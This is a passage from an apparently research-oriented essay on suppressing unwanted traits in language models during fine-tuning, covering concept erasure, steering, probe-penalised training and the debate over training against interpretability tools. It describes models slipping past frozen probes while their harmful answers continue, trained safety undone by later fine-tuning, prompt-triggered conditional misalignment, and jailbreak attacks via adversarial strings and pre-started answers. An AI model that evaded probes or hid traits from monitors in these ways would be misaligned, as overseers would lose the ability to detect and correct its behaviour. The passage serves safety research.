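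The condition determines which direction to project out. In the earlier example, the on-trait answers had activations (9, 5) and (−1, 5), the neutral ones had (6, 1) and (−4, 1), and the probe's direction was (0, 1). Projecting out the probe's direction leaves the class means 3 apart in the first coordinate, so a linear classifier can still beat guessing. Projecting out the mean difference, (3, 4), makes the means equal. Projecting out principal components makes the means equal only if the mean difference lies in the components' span.

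Many transformations equalise the means, and the LEACE formula picks the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For two classes, if Σ is invertible, it simplifies to

r(h) = h − c(h)δ, where c(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the mean difference, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance of all the activations together. In the example, c(h) works out to (h₂ − 3)/4, where h₂ is the second coordinate:

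| Answer | Before | c(h) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-trait | (9, 5) | 0.5 | (7.5, 3) |
| On-trait | (−1, 5) | 0.5 | (−2.5, 3) |
| Neutral | (6, 1) | −0.5 | (7.5, 3) |
| Neutral | (−4, 1) | −0.5 | (−2.5, 3) |

LEACE measures the trait along the probe's direction but removes it along the mean difference δ, so it is an oblique projection, unlike the perpendicular one in concept ablation fine-tuning. Its mean squared change is 6.25, compared with 15.25 for a perpendicular projection along δ around the same overall mean.

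In this example, the two classes end up identical, so no classifier could separate them, but LEACE usually protects only against linear classifiers. For example, if on-trait answers have values of −3 and 3 along some direction and neutral answers have −1 and 1, the means are equal, but squaring the values separates the classes perfectly. Transformer layers are nonlinear and could in principle do something similar. *LEACE* argues that linear erasure may still be enough in practice, because networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces.

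Even a linear score can remain informative by AUROC, because equal means don't force AUROC to 0.5, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. If four on-trait answers score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and every neutral answer scores 0, the means are equal but the AUROC is 0.75. A developer who checks an erasure by AUROC could therefore find a signal even though the erasure worked as guaranteed.

LEACE's guarantee also covers only the labelled answers. For a two-way label, LEACE removes at most one direction, which is enough for those answers but may miss how the same trait appears on other prompts. Fine-tuning also changes the activations, so an eraser computed beforehand may no longer equalise the two classes' mean activations.

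### Changing only the gradient

Concept ablation fine-tuning changes both the activations and the gradient. Grant and colleagues changed only the gradient, at every token and at the output of all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Let s be the signed amount by which gradient descent would move an activation along the "evil" direction. They either set s to zero, replaced it with −|s| (attenuation), or replaced it with |s| (amplification). For two tokens with s = 0.3 and s = −0.1, attenuation gives −0.3 and −0.1, and amplification gives 0.3 and 0.1.

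These are the results after one epoch, meaning one pass over the data:

| Training data | Component along the "evil" direction | Malice | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | unchanged | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Malicious | deleted | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Malicious | forced to attenuate | 0.5 | 81.8 |
| Malicious | forced to amplify | 96.1 | 31.0 |
| Normal | forced to amplify | 97.7 | 47.5 |

The normal data produced no malice when the gradient was unchanged. On the malicious data, the same changes along a random direction left malice between 90.2 and 91.8. The sign of the push along the trait direction can therefore determine whether the model becomes malicious, but removing the push has little effect.

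One reason could be that the same weights affect many directions. Suppose a single weight w produces the activation (0.5w, w), and v is (1, 0). If the gradient along the second coordinate raises w by 1, the first coordinate rises by 0.5, even though we deleted the gradient along v. Later layers could also learn to respond more strongly to the malice already in the stream.

Nadaf got a similar result with gradients on the weights. When Nadaf prevented the matrices that write to the residual stream from updating along the persona subspace, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This result and Nadaf's success with projecting activations suggest that concept ablation fine-tuning works mainly by changing the forward pass. The comparison is indirect, because Nadaf trained a different set of matrices in the two experiments and Grant and colleagues didn't project activations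 at all.

Deleting the component has a larger effect when it is part of a defence. In one-epoch runs with preventative steering, deletion raised malice from 23.6 to 43.2. With inoculation prompts, deletion barely changed malice (1.2 before, 1.1 after), so the prompts' protection evidently doesn't depend on a push along this direction.

Forcing the sign in either direction makes the model collapse if training continues, although forced attenuation may look like an excellent defence after one epoch. When Grant and colleagues continued forced attenuation for three epochs, the loss fell to 2.03 and then rose to 7.61, the model's output became incoherent, and the average projection onto the "evil" direction went from −22.8 to −859.8. In ordinary training, pushes at different tokens can cancel, so the activations settle. For example, components of 0.3 and −0.3 sum to zero, but forced attenuation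 turns both into −0.3. The push therefore continues even when the data no longer require it, and the activations drift further at every step.

### How adding and removing can both reduce a trait

Adding a direction and projecting it out both stop training from rewarding weight changes that produce more of the trait, even though they look like opposite interventions. Adding the direction supplies the trait without any change to the weights, while projecting it out makes the loss independent of the trait component.

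The two methods should have different effects on a model that already has the trait. In the one-weight model, adding 2 lowers the trait from 3 to 1, whereas projection leaves it at 3. Projection may therefore be better at preventing a trait than at removing one the model has already learned.

They should also differ when the developer has found only part of the concept. Let x be the trait component along the known direction and y the component along another direction that the developer has missed. Suppose the model starts at x = 2 and y = 0, and the loss is ½(x + y − 3)². If gradient descent changes both at the same rate, the results are:

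| During training | Final x | Final y | Trait at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Add 2 along x | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Project x out | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Subtract 2 along x | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

While the projection hides x, y has to rise until it supplies all of the trait in the data. Removing the projection adds the original x back, so the model ends up with more of the trait than if it had trained with no defence. Incomplete projection therefore behaves like subtraction. In practice, training may end before y has risen that far, and none of the experiments above showed such an overshoot with projection.

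There is some evidence that subtracting a direction during fine-tuning can increase misalignment. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, though they ran each condition only once. When they projected the persona direction out at two other model sizes, misalignment fell in both.

Projection also destroys information that addition preserves. Adding a fixed vector to (2, 1) and (5, 1) leaves them 3 apart, but projecting out (1, 0) turns both into (0, 1). If the model also uses that direction for something useful, later layers have to train without that information. But projection needs no coefficient, and it works the same whether the direction points toward or away from the trait.

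Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering on their nine training sets. On average, concept ablation fine-tuning gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than the best methods did, although results varied strongly between sets. In three of the sets, the unwanted trait is hard to bring out with a prompt: writing in a cipher, hate speech, and sycophancy in a model without instruction training. On these sets, concept ablation fine-tuning was only slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods. Preventative steering worked on the cipher and hate speech sets, but neither method suppressed the sycophancy.

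The low average may be partly due to how Riché and colleagues chose the subspace. They took it from data unrelated to the task, to make the comparison with their own adapters fairer, whereas Casademunt and colleagues took it from a model fine-tuned on the task data. A subspace from other data could miss some of the directions through which the model learns the trait from the task data, and judging by the toy model, projection is especially sensitive to missing directions.

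## Penalising the probe's score

Probe-guided fine-tuning, unlike steering and projection, acts only through the loss, so gradient descent has to find weights that lower the probe's score. The most detailed test is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, which used probes to make two compliant models less harmful and a reasoning model more honest.

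### The two parts of the loss

As before, the penalty on a token with probe score z is max(0, 1 + z):

| Probe score z | Position | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | well inside the harmful side | 3 |
| 0 | on the boundary | 1 |
| −1 | on the harmless side, with the full margin | 0 |

The loss uses the average penalty over all tokens in the model's answers, which for these three tokens would be about 1.33. The 1 in the formula is a safety margin. A token with z = −0.5 is already on the harmless side but still gets a penalty of 0.5, and the loss stops pushing the score down only at −1. The researchers also tried cross-entropy, which keeps pushing slightly however low the score is, and it made almost no difference. With a group of 16 probes, the loss adds their penalties together. If three of the probes score a token at 1, −0.5 and −2, they contribute 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5.

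A model could satisfy this penalty by becoming useless, since a long run of blanks presumably has harmless activations. The loss therefore has a second term:

loss = average penalty + β · KL(original ‖ current)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's predictions have drifted from the original model's. At each position in a text, it adds up p ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the original model's probability for the token and q is the current model's. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. The researchers set β to 4 for one model and 16 for the other two, so this drift would add 0.89 or 3.6 to the loss. At β = 16, a change that reduces the average penalty by 1 lowers the loss only if it raises the divergence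 by less than about 0.06.

This term covers only harmless exchanges, so it penalises the model little for changing its answers to harmful requests, as long as its other answers stay much the same.

### One step of training

The harmfulness experiments start from two models that comply with most harmful requests. One is Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never had training to refuse. The other is a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the refusal behaviour. After fitting a first probe on labelled answers, they repeat the following steps:

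1. They draw 8 harmful and 8 benign prompts, and the current model answers each one in up to 256 tokens.
2. The probe scores every token of the answers at layer 19, which gives the average penalty.
3. The current model processes 16 harmless exchanges from a fixed pool of 1,000, which gives the KL term.
4. Gradient descent updates the LoRA adapters once, while the probe stays fixed.
5. The changed model processes the original labelled answers again, and the probe trains for another 2,000 small steps on the new activations, starting from its current weights.

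Runs with a frozen probe skip step 5. A run lasts 50 training steps, so the model trains on only 800 of its own answers. Each refit uses more text than that, since it requires activations from 1,500 labelled answers, but the model only has to read them.

The model generates the text before the penalty is computed, and the gradient cannot pass back through the choice of tokens. It can only change the activations that go with those tokens. Behaviour changes indirectly, when the altered activations at layer 19 lead the later layers to predict different tokens. The penalty's gradient also reaches only the adapters up to layer 19. Later adapters learn only from the KL term, which trains them to keep the model's output on harmless text unchanged despite the changes in earlier layers.

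For honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used prompts that instruct the model to deceive, placed probes at 16 layers (20 to 35), and trained for 30 steps.

### How activations get past a frozen probe

The penalty applies to the answers to benign prompts as well as harmful ones, so it pushes every token with a score above −1 in the same direction. The easiest way to lower it may be to move everything at once. Suppose a batch has two harmful and two harmless tokens, and early layers learn to add a constant vector that lowers every score by 3:

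| Token | Score at the start | Score after the shift, frozen probe | Score after the shift, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Harmful | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Harmless | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Harmless | −2 | −5 | −2 |
| **Average penalty** | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The shift removes the penalty, but the average harmful score is still 3 higher than the average harmless score. The later layers can learn to compensate for the constant vector, and the model then keeps writing the same harmful answers.

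In the frozen runs, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 in both models and with every type of probe. Harmfulness here is the average StrongREJECT score over 100 harmful requests, where a judge model rates how much usable help each answer gives from 0 to 1. A developer who watched only the loss would have thought that the training had worked. The probe's average scores for harmful and benign answers fell together. In Llama, the activations for both began to drift across the boundary together within the first five steps.

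Refitting the probe removes the gain from a uniform shift because the boundary moves with the activations. In the last column of the table, the refitted probe has raised its constant term b by 3, and the penalty is back at 1.25. The penalty will stay lower only if the activations during the model's own answers become more like those that go with harmless labelled answers.

### What updated probes change

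After each run, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. They then put 40 new harmful requests to it:

| Model and probe type | Before training | Frozen probe | Updated probe | New probe from scratch at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
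| Mistral, 16 curved probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 curved probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Refitting the probe matters far more than which type of probe is used, and restarting from random weights instead of the old ones makes little difference. The smaller gaps in the table are hard to interpret, because the Llama checkpoint trained with 16 new probes at each step scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.38 in another on the same 40 requests. On Mistral, using between 1 and 64 curved probes gave mostly overlapping trade-offs between safety and usefulness, and a single linear probe did about as well.

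The trained models kept their general abilities, although this is partly because the checkpoints were selected for it. They also refused at most 6% of 250 safe requests in a test of excessive caution.

In the runs with a single linear probe, refitting turned the probe's weight vector by up to about 90 degrees. Such a turn can penalise an activation that had no penalty under the previous probe. For example, under the earlier toy probe, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the activation (0.8, −0.6) has z = −1 and a penalty of 0. If refitting turns w by 90 degrees to (0.8, −0.6) and leaves b unchanged, the same activation has z = 0 and a penalty of 1.

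The right angle means that a direction found before this kind of training could be a poor guide to the model afterwards. It doesn't prove that the model now represents harmfulness in a completely different way, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, two perpendicular directions can both separate the same answers. Refitting may just pick whichever one currently separates them best.

### Honesty under pressure

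On MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs, Qwen3-14B stayed honest on 47% of 100 prompts before training. Updated probes raised this as follows:

| Training | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| 16 curved probes | 0.70 |
| 16 linear probes | 0.75 |

For example, one prompt calls for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. When asked directly, the original model answers that the animal was real, but it still writes the article, with invented whistleblowers. The model trained with 16 curved probes responds that the claim is false and lists fossil evidence.

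The improvement is encouraging because neither the training prompts nor the labelled lies came from MASK. Its size is less certain, because the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest honesty on the same 100 prompts they used for the reported results. This favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. With 100 prompts, a score of 0.70 also has a standard error of nearly 0.05, so the ranking of the three probe types could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

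Some people would also not want all of this honesty. When a user asked for only a social media post arguing that the Earth is flat, the model trained with one linear probe wrote a post debunking the idea. That counts as a success on MASK, but it would not help a novelist who needed the post for a character.

### Comparison with preference training and steering

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard way of training on output alone, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers compared DPO, probe-guided fine-tuning and two kinds of inference-time steering on Mistral, using the same 500 to 5,000 pairs of harmless and harmful answers for each. Probe-guided fine-tuning gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than steering at every dataset size. It also beat DPO with fewer than 5,000 pairs and performed about as well with 5,000.

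They also tested the models under two common attacks. One uses automated search to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the request. The other starts the model's answer with a few compliant words and lets the model continue.

| Model and training | Direct request | Added string | Started answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
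| Mistral, DPO with 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, DPO with 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Mistral, one updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, 16 updated curved probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Llama, DPO with 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Llama, DPO with 5,000 pairs | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Llama, one updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
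| Llama, 16 updated curved probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

(The labelled answers behind the probes in this table did not come in pairs, so the match with DPO is only approximate.)

The penalty has its clearest advantage when the answer has already been started. This may be because it covers every token of an answer, so the training does not depend on a refusal in the opening words. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09 on direct requests but 0.59 when the answer had already been started.

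DPO has the lowest score for Llama with the added string, but I would not read much into that. The string lowered the harmfulness of the untrained Llama from 0.76 to 0.34, so when a model already complies, the string seems to disrupt the answer more than it helps the attacker. Neither attack was designed to target probe-guided fine-tuning, and the researchers call the robustness results a proof of concept.

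### What the models write instead of refusing

A penalty on activations rules out some answers without specifying a good one. In the harmfulness experiments, the trained models rarely declined, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers at the chosen checkpoints with updated probes. Many answers instead reinterpreted the request. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained only placeholders or made-up functions. Others drifted to an unrelated subject, such as a meditation on the beauty of nature in response to a request about counterfeit money.

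A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, was broken text. One of Llama's answers began by introducing a strategy for writing fake customer reviews and then counted upwards from 1. StrongREJECT scores such an answer as harmless because nobody could use it, so some of the very low scores in the tables come from broken answers. Broken answers may be tolerable if only malicious users see them. But a person whose innocent question resembles a harmful one would be better served by a plain refusal, which at least explains what went wrong.

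In the honesty experiments, by contrast, the answers stayed coherent and relevant. This is likely because Qwen3-14B could already give honest answers, so the penalty could shift it from one existing behaviour to another. Mistral had not been trained to refuse, and the researchers had removed Llama's refusals. If this explanation is right, probe-guided fine-tuning should produce better answers when the model already has an acceptable alternative or when training includes some examples of good refusals. The harmfulness experiments included neither case.

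### How easily later training undoes it

One benefit of the lack of refusals is resistance to an attack that often makes models compliant, in which someone with access to the weights finds the direction associated with refusal and removes it. Removing the direction raised the harmfulness score of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07, presumably because their safety didn't depend on refusing. Models trained with a new probe at each step were less resistant, and the scores of three of the four rose by 0.18 to 0.22.

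Ordinary fine-tuning is a much bigger problem. The researchers took four probe-trained Llama models and fine-tuned them on 400 conversations, none of them harmful. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained with 16 updated curved probes, and the other three lost their safety too. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct went through the same training and barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. (When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, all the models, including the original, ended between 0.66 and 0.87.)

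The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the probe-trained safety is a small adjustment to a model that is still compliant underneath, and that further training overwrites it. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses this method should apply it after all other fine-tuning, and should not expect its effect to last if customers fine-tune the model themselves.

### Earlier penalties, on sycophancy and toxicity

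The idea of subtracting a probe's score is older than these experiments. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, applied it to a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people will like an answer. People often like flattery, so reward models tend to favour it. Papadatos and Freedman fitted a sycophancy probe inside the reward model and corrected the reward R with the probe's score S:

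corrected reward = R − λS

Suppose flattering feedback on a poem has R = 5 and S = 4, while candid feedback has R = 4 and S = −2. With λ = 0.5, the candid feedback has the higher corrected reward, 5 compared with 3.

To test this, they had a language model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the one with the highest reward. They measured sycophancy by how much more positive the comments were when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. Choosing from more comments increased sycophancy with the ordinary reward and reduced it with the corrected one. They never trained the language model, so its weights could not adapt to the probe. The result shows that the score can be used to select less sycophantic answers, which is much easier than keeping the score accurate while a model is trained against it by gradient descent.

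Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did train a language model, and on data that contained the trait. This is closer to the problem that preventative steering is meant to solve. They fine-tuned the small model Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic internet comments, as a developer might do to teach a model what the comments contain without making it toxic. Their loss was the ordinary one plus the toxicity probability from a frozen probe:

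loss = ordinary loss + λ · p(toxic)

The share of toxic replies was 22% before fine-tuning, 38% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35% with the penalty. The last two results differ by only three replies on 100 test prompts, in a single run. The penalty may have been too weak, or the model may have partly got around the probe, whose AUROC fell slightly. The training examples may also have outweighed the penalty, since the two have opposing effects, as in the earlier toy loss.

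The September 2026 experiments trained the model only on its own answers and did not test updated probes on toxic or malicious examples. So the strongest results for probe-guided fine-tuning come from repairing a model, not from protecting one while it learns from bad data.

### Scores as rewards and as labels

A developer can also use the probe's score without sending a gradient through the probe. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probe scores as the rewards and tests this on hallucination. The method suits open-ended tasks, where having another model judge every answer would be expensive. After training, a developer can also use the same scores to pick the best of several answers.

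Another option is to use the score to choose which of two answers counts as preferred. Wehner and Fritz had Gemma write five replies to each toxic comment, took the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred answer and the one with the highest as the rejected answer, and trained on the pairs with DPO. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when they chose the pairs with an ordinary text classifier. Using the score this way worked much better than their penalty, but the two experiments also differ in their training data, since the DPO model learned from its own replies and not from toxic comments.

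Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, use a probe as a lie detector to save on expensive labelling. Cheap labellers often prefer a pleasant lie, so the detector sends suspicious answers to a more careful reviewer, and the model trains on the resulting preferences. With reinforcement learning, this produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies or the KL term was strong enough. Their study and others also show that models can learn to evade the monitors they are trained against.

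### The dispute over training on internals

The approach is controversial because the model may learn to evade the probe. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 post of that name. His argument, as quoted in Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), is that developers need these tools to find out when a model is misbehaving, and that training on the tools' results teaches the model to defeat them. Developers then lose sight of the model's reasoning when they most need to see it. Mowshowitz concludes that they should train only on the final output.

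Byrnes thinks this is right for language models, unless interpretability one day becomes thorough enough to detect every bad thought. He makes an exception for systems modelled on his view of the human brain, which would store beliefs and desires separately. A tool could read the beliefs and its output could train only the desires, so training would not directly alter what the tool reads. He adds that subtler problems could still arise. Language models do not have this separation, so the exception does not immediately help a developer with a probe.

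Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended research on using model internals in training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as a proxy but forbid internals. Some aims may also be easier to specify through internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing that someone is watching.

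Nanda agrees that the strongest objection is the loss of a test set, because a detector can no longer test the model independently once it has been used in training. But he doubts that today's detectors are good enough to rely on for such tests. Other kinds of tools may also keep working if one fails. For example, a nonlinear probe might still work when a linear one doesn't, or probes for other concepts might still work when the probe for one concept fails.

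In the comments, a reader defended the distinction between training on outputs and training on internals. Someone who trains on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning, and someone who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but after training on the activations there is no deeper level left to check. The reader also expected companies to assume that a useful technique was safe until proven otherwise. I find the first point a persuasive reason to keep some tools out of training, but it leaves open how many tools a given kind of training would make unreliable, which researchers can measure.

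Nanda also expects the risk to depend on what else the model could do to lower its loss. If the model can only fit the data by getting around the intervention, gradient descent will probably find a way to do that. If it can fit the data equally well without the unwanted trait, a modest penalty may be enough to steer it towards that solution.

His most testable worry is that refitting the probe throughout training puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. With a frozen probe, he expects that a developer could fit a new one after training. The choice is awkward because only the updated probes changed behaviour in the September 2026 experiments.

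### Whether a new probe still works

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests this worry directly. The researchers took the models trained with updated probes, fitted new linear probes from scratch and measured AUROC on held-out answers:

| Model and property | Before training | After training with one linear probe | After training with 16 curved probes |
|---|---|---|---|
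| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The new probes work nearly as well as those fitted before training, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The frozen runs gave similar results for harmfulness, which supports Nanda's expectation about frozen probes. On other datasets, the largest drop after training with updated probes was from 0.97 to 0.91. On MASK, monitoring for dishonesty was already poor and became slightly worse, with the AUROC falling from 0.73 to 0.72 or 0.69.

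In Wehner and Fritz's DPO experiments, a new probe had an AUROC of 0.93 after the model was trained on pairs chosen by one probe, and 0.99 when ten probes chose the pairs. More surprisingly, it reached only 0.77 when the text classifier chose them. So training on outputs alone may also damage a developer's ability to monitor a model, which Mowshowitz's rule does not account for. But these are noisy results from one run on a very small model.

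This evidence counts against the claim that training on a probe always ruins monitoring. It is weaker evidence against Nanda's worry, because he expects the damage to build up as refitting and training continue, and these runs lasted at most 50 steps. When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch at every step, there was a slight sign of such damage, as harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers. Other layers still gave good results.

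The main test also used labelled answers from existing datasets, so it shows that the trained model's activations still differ between harmful and harmless text written by someone else. A deployed monitor has to detect harm in the model's own answers, which could be harder because training pushed the activations during those answers towards the harmless side. In the bomb example, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in what had become a harmless recipe. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still represents the harmful concept, but the probe could equally be reacting to alarming words, in which case it would raise false alarms.

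A developer who wants to keep monitoring a model after this kind of training should therefore fit a new probe and set a new threshold. A good AUROC doesn't show that the old probe still works, because AUROC ignores the threshold. In the earlier table of four tokens, the frozen probe has an AUROC of 1 after the shift, but it no longer flags any harmful tokens.

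## Side effects and how to test for them

Fitting a new probe shows whether a trained model can still be monitored, but most side effects appear in behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to the trait. Developers usually measure a steered model's trait score, coherence and MMLU score. All three can be acceptable even when the model's willingness to help with dangerous requests has changed a great deal.

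### What preventative steering does to refusals

Tang and colleagues steered against sycophancy and hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. For each trait and model, they fine-tuned on data showing the trait while steering with coefficients from 0 to 3, then removed the vector. They tested the resulting models on harmful requests from three benchmarks. HarmBench measures attack success, the share of requests for which a classifier labels the response as supplying the harmful content. StrongREJECT is the harmfulness score used in the probe experiments. They used only the unsafe requests from XSTest, which also contains safe requests that sound unsafe.

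Steering against hallucination changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination:

| Model | Attack success on HarmBench, coefficient 0 | Attack success, coefficient 3 | Hallucination score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

Most of the change in refusals happened at coefficients up to 1.25. In that range, the hallucination score was still above 96, as it had been without steering, so a developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the vector did almost nothing. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and MMLU barely changed.

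Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied by benchmark. On Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the 7B Qwen model, the HarmBench rate fell from 20% to 14% and the StrongREJECT rate from 17% to 5%, but XSTest compliance rose slightly. On the 14B model, the HarmBench rate stayed at 48%, the StrongREJECT rate fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these benchmarks on the 14B model could therefore have concluded that steering made it safer, less safe or neither, depending on the benchmark.

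Each of these numbers comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The HarmBench percentages they report are all consistent with a set of 159 prompts. If the set is that size, successful attacks on Llama rose from 13 to 19, which is little more than one standard error and could easily be chance. The decreases under hallucination steering are far too large to be chance, and they appear in all three models. The shape of the curves is less certain. On Llama, attack success fell to its lowest point, 14.5%, at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0%, which might be an effect of oversteering or just variation between runs.

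### Why a lower attack success may not mean a safer model

In the table, steering against hallucination may mostly undo damage that fine-tuning did to the model's refusals, rather than make the model safer than it was before fine-tuning. The hallucination data seem to erode refusals on their own. Without steering, Llama's attack success was 8% after training on the sycophancy data and 61% after training on the hallucination data. The corresponding rates were 20% and 72% for the smaller Qwen model, and 48% and 91% for the larger one.

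Tang and colleagues ran the safety benchmarks only on fine-tuned models, so their results can't show whether a steered model refuses more or fewer harmful requests than the original model did. The finding that steering preserves some refusals is still useful to a developer who has to train on data that weaken them. But the results don't show that adding a hallucination vector would make a model safer when its fine-tuning data don't affect refusals.

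The recovery was also incomplete. HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores approached zero on both Qwen models, but XSTest compliance levelled off at roughly 25 to 30% on the 7B model and 37 to 43% on the 14B model. Steering evidently restored refusals for some kinds of harmful request but not others.

The link may come from how developers extract the hallucination vector. The prompts for the on-trait answers tell the model to make something up rather than say it doesn't know, so the difference between on-trait and neutral answers may include a general readiness to answer. If the vector supplies this readiness during training, the weights learn less of it, and the finished model declines to answer more often.

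If this untested explanation is right, the steered model should also decline more harmless requests. XSTest's safe requests would test this, but Tang and colleagues didn't report results for them. Without such a check, we can't rule out that attacks rarely succeed partly because the model has become unhelpful.

The audit shows that a developer can't infer a vector's effect on refusals from its name. The clearest reduction in sycophancy, on Llama, came with a small rise in attack success on HarmBench. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) recommends a wider evaluation for steering at inference, covering the target behaviour, unrelated abilities, refusal of harmful requests, and safety under adversarial prompts. This evaluation suits preventative steering equally well.

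### Traits that return in a particular context

A fine-tuned model can pass every test under one system prompt and show the unwanted trait under another. Researchers call such a trait conditional. It can arise because fine-tuning only requires the model to fit the examples in the context where they appear. If every malicious answer in the training data follows the same system prompt, the model can learn to give malicious answers only after that prompt.

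The clearest evidence of this in steered models is that their malice dropped when Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt. The same change lowered the malice score of a model trained with inoculation prompts from 31.6 to 1.2, but lowered the score of a model trained with a random vector by only about 5 points. So most of the malice that remained despite the two working defences was tied to the training context, while almost all of the malice learned without an effective defence carried over to the new prompt.

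In this case, the training prompt was a bland description of the model as a chatbot, which a user could easily write by accident.

Most other tests of conditional traits concern inoculation prompting, where the training prompt is an obvious trigger. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, on subjects such as medicine and finance. Every example included the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They asked the models unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was reasonably coherent. On average, the 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Prompts that asked for risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate.

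A prompt that looks harmless can trigger the unwanted behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on data that makes them identify as Hitler, using an inoculation prompt that told them to answer personal questions as a famous person of the 20th century might. Without a system prompt, none of the resulting models identified as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt restored, they did so in 90% of answers, and slight paraphrases of it also produced high rates. General misalignment was 2% without a system prompt and up to 13% with some test prompts, compared with 11% in models trained without the inoculation prompt. In a related experiment, an instruction to adopt an "HHH" (helpful, honest and harmless) character significantly increased misalignment.

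A developer can't try every possible prompt, so it would help to know which ones are likely to bring the trait back. Similar wording is an unreliable guide. Kwon and colleagues got better predictions from the activation at the last token before the answer begins. They average this activation over all the training examples, with the inoculation prompt included, to get a reference vector μ. For a candidate prompt t, they compute

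similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

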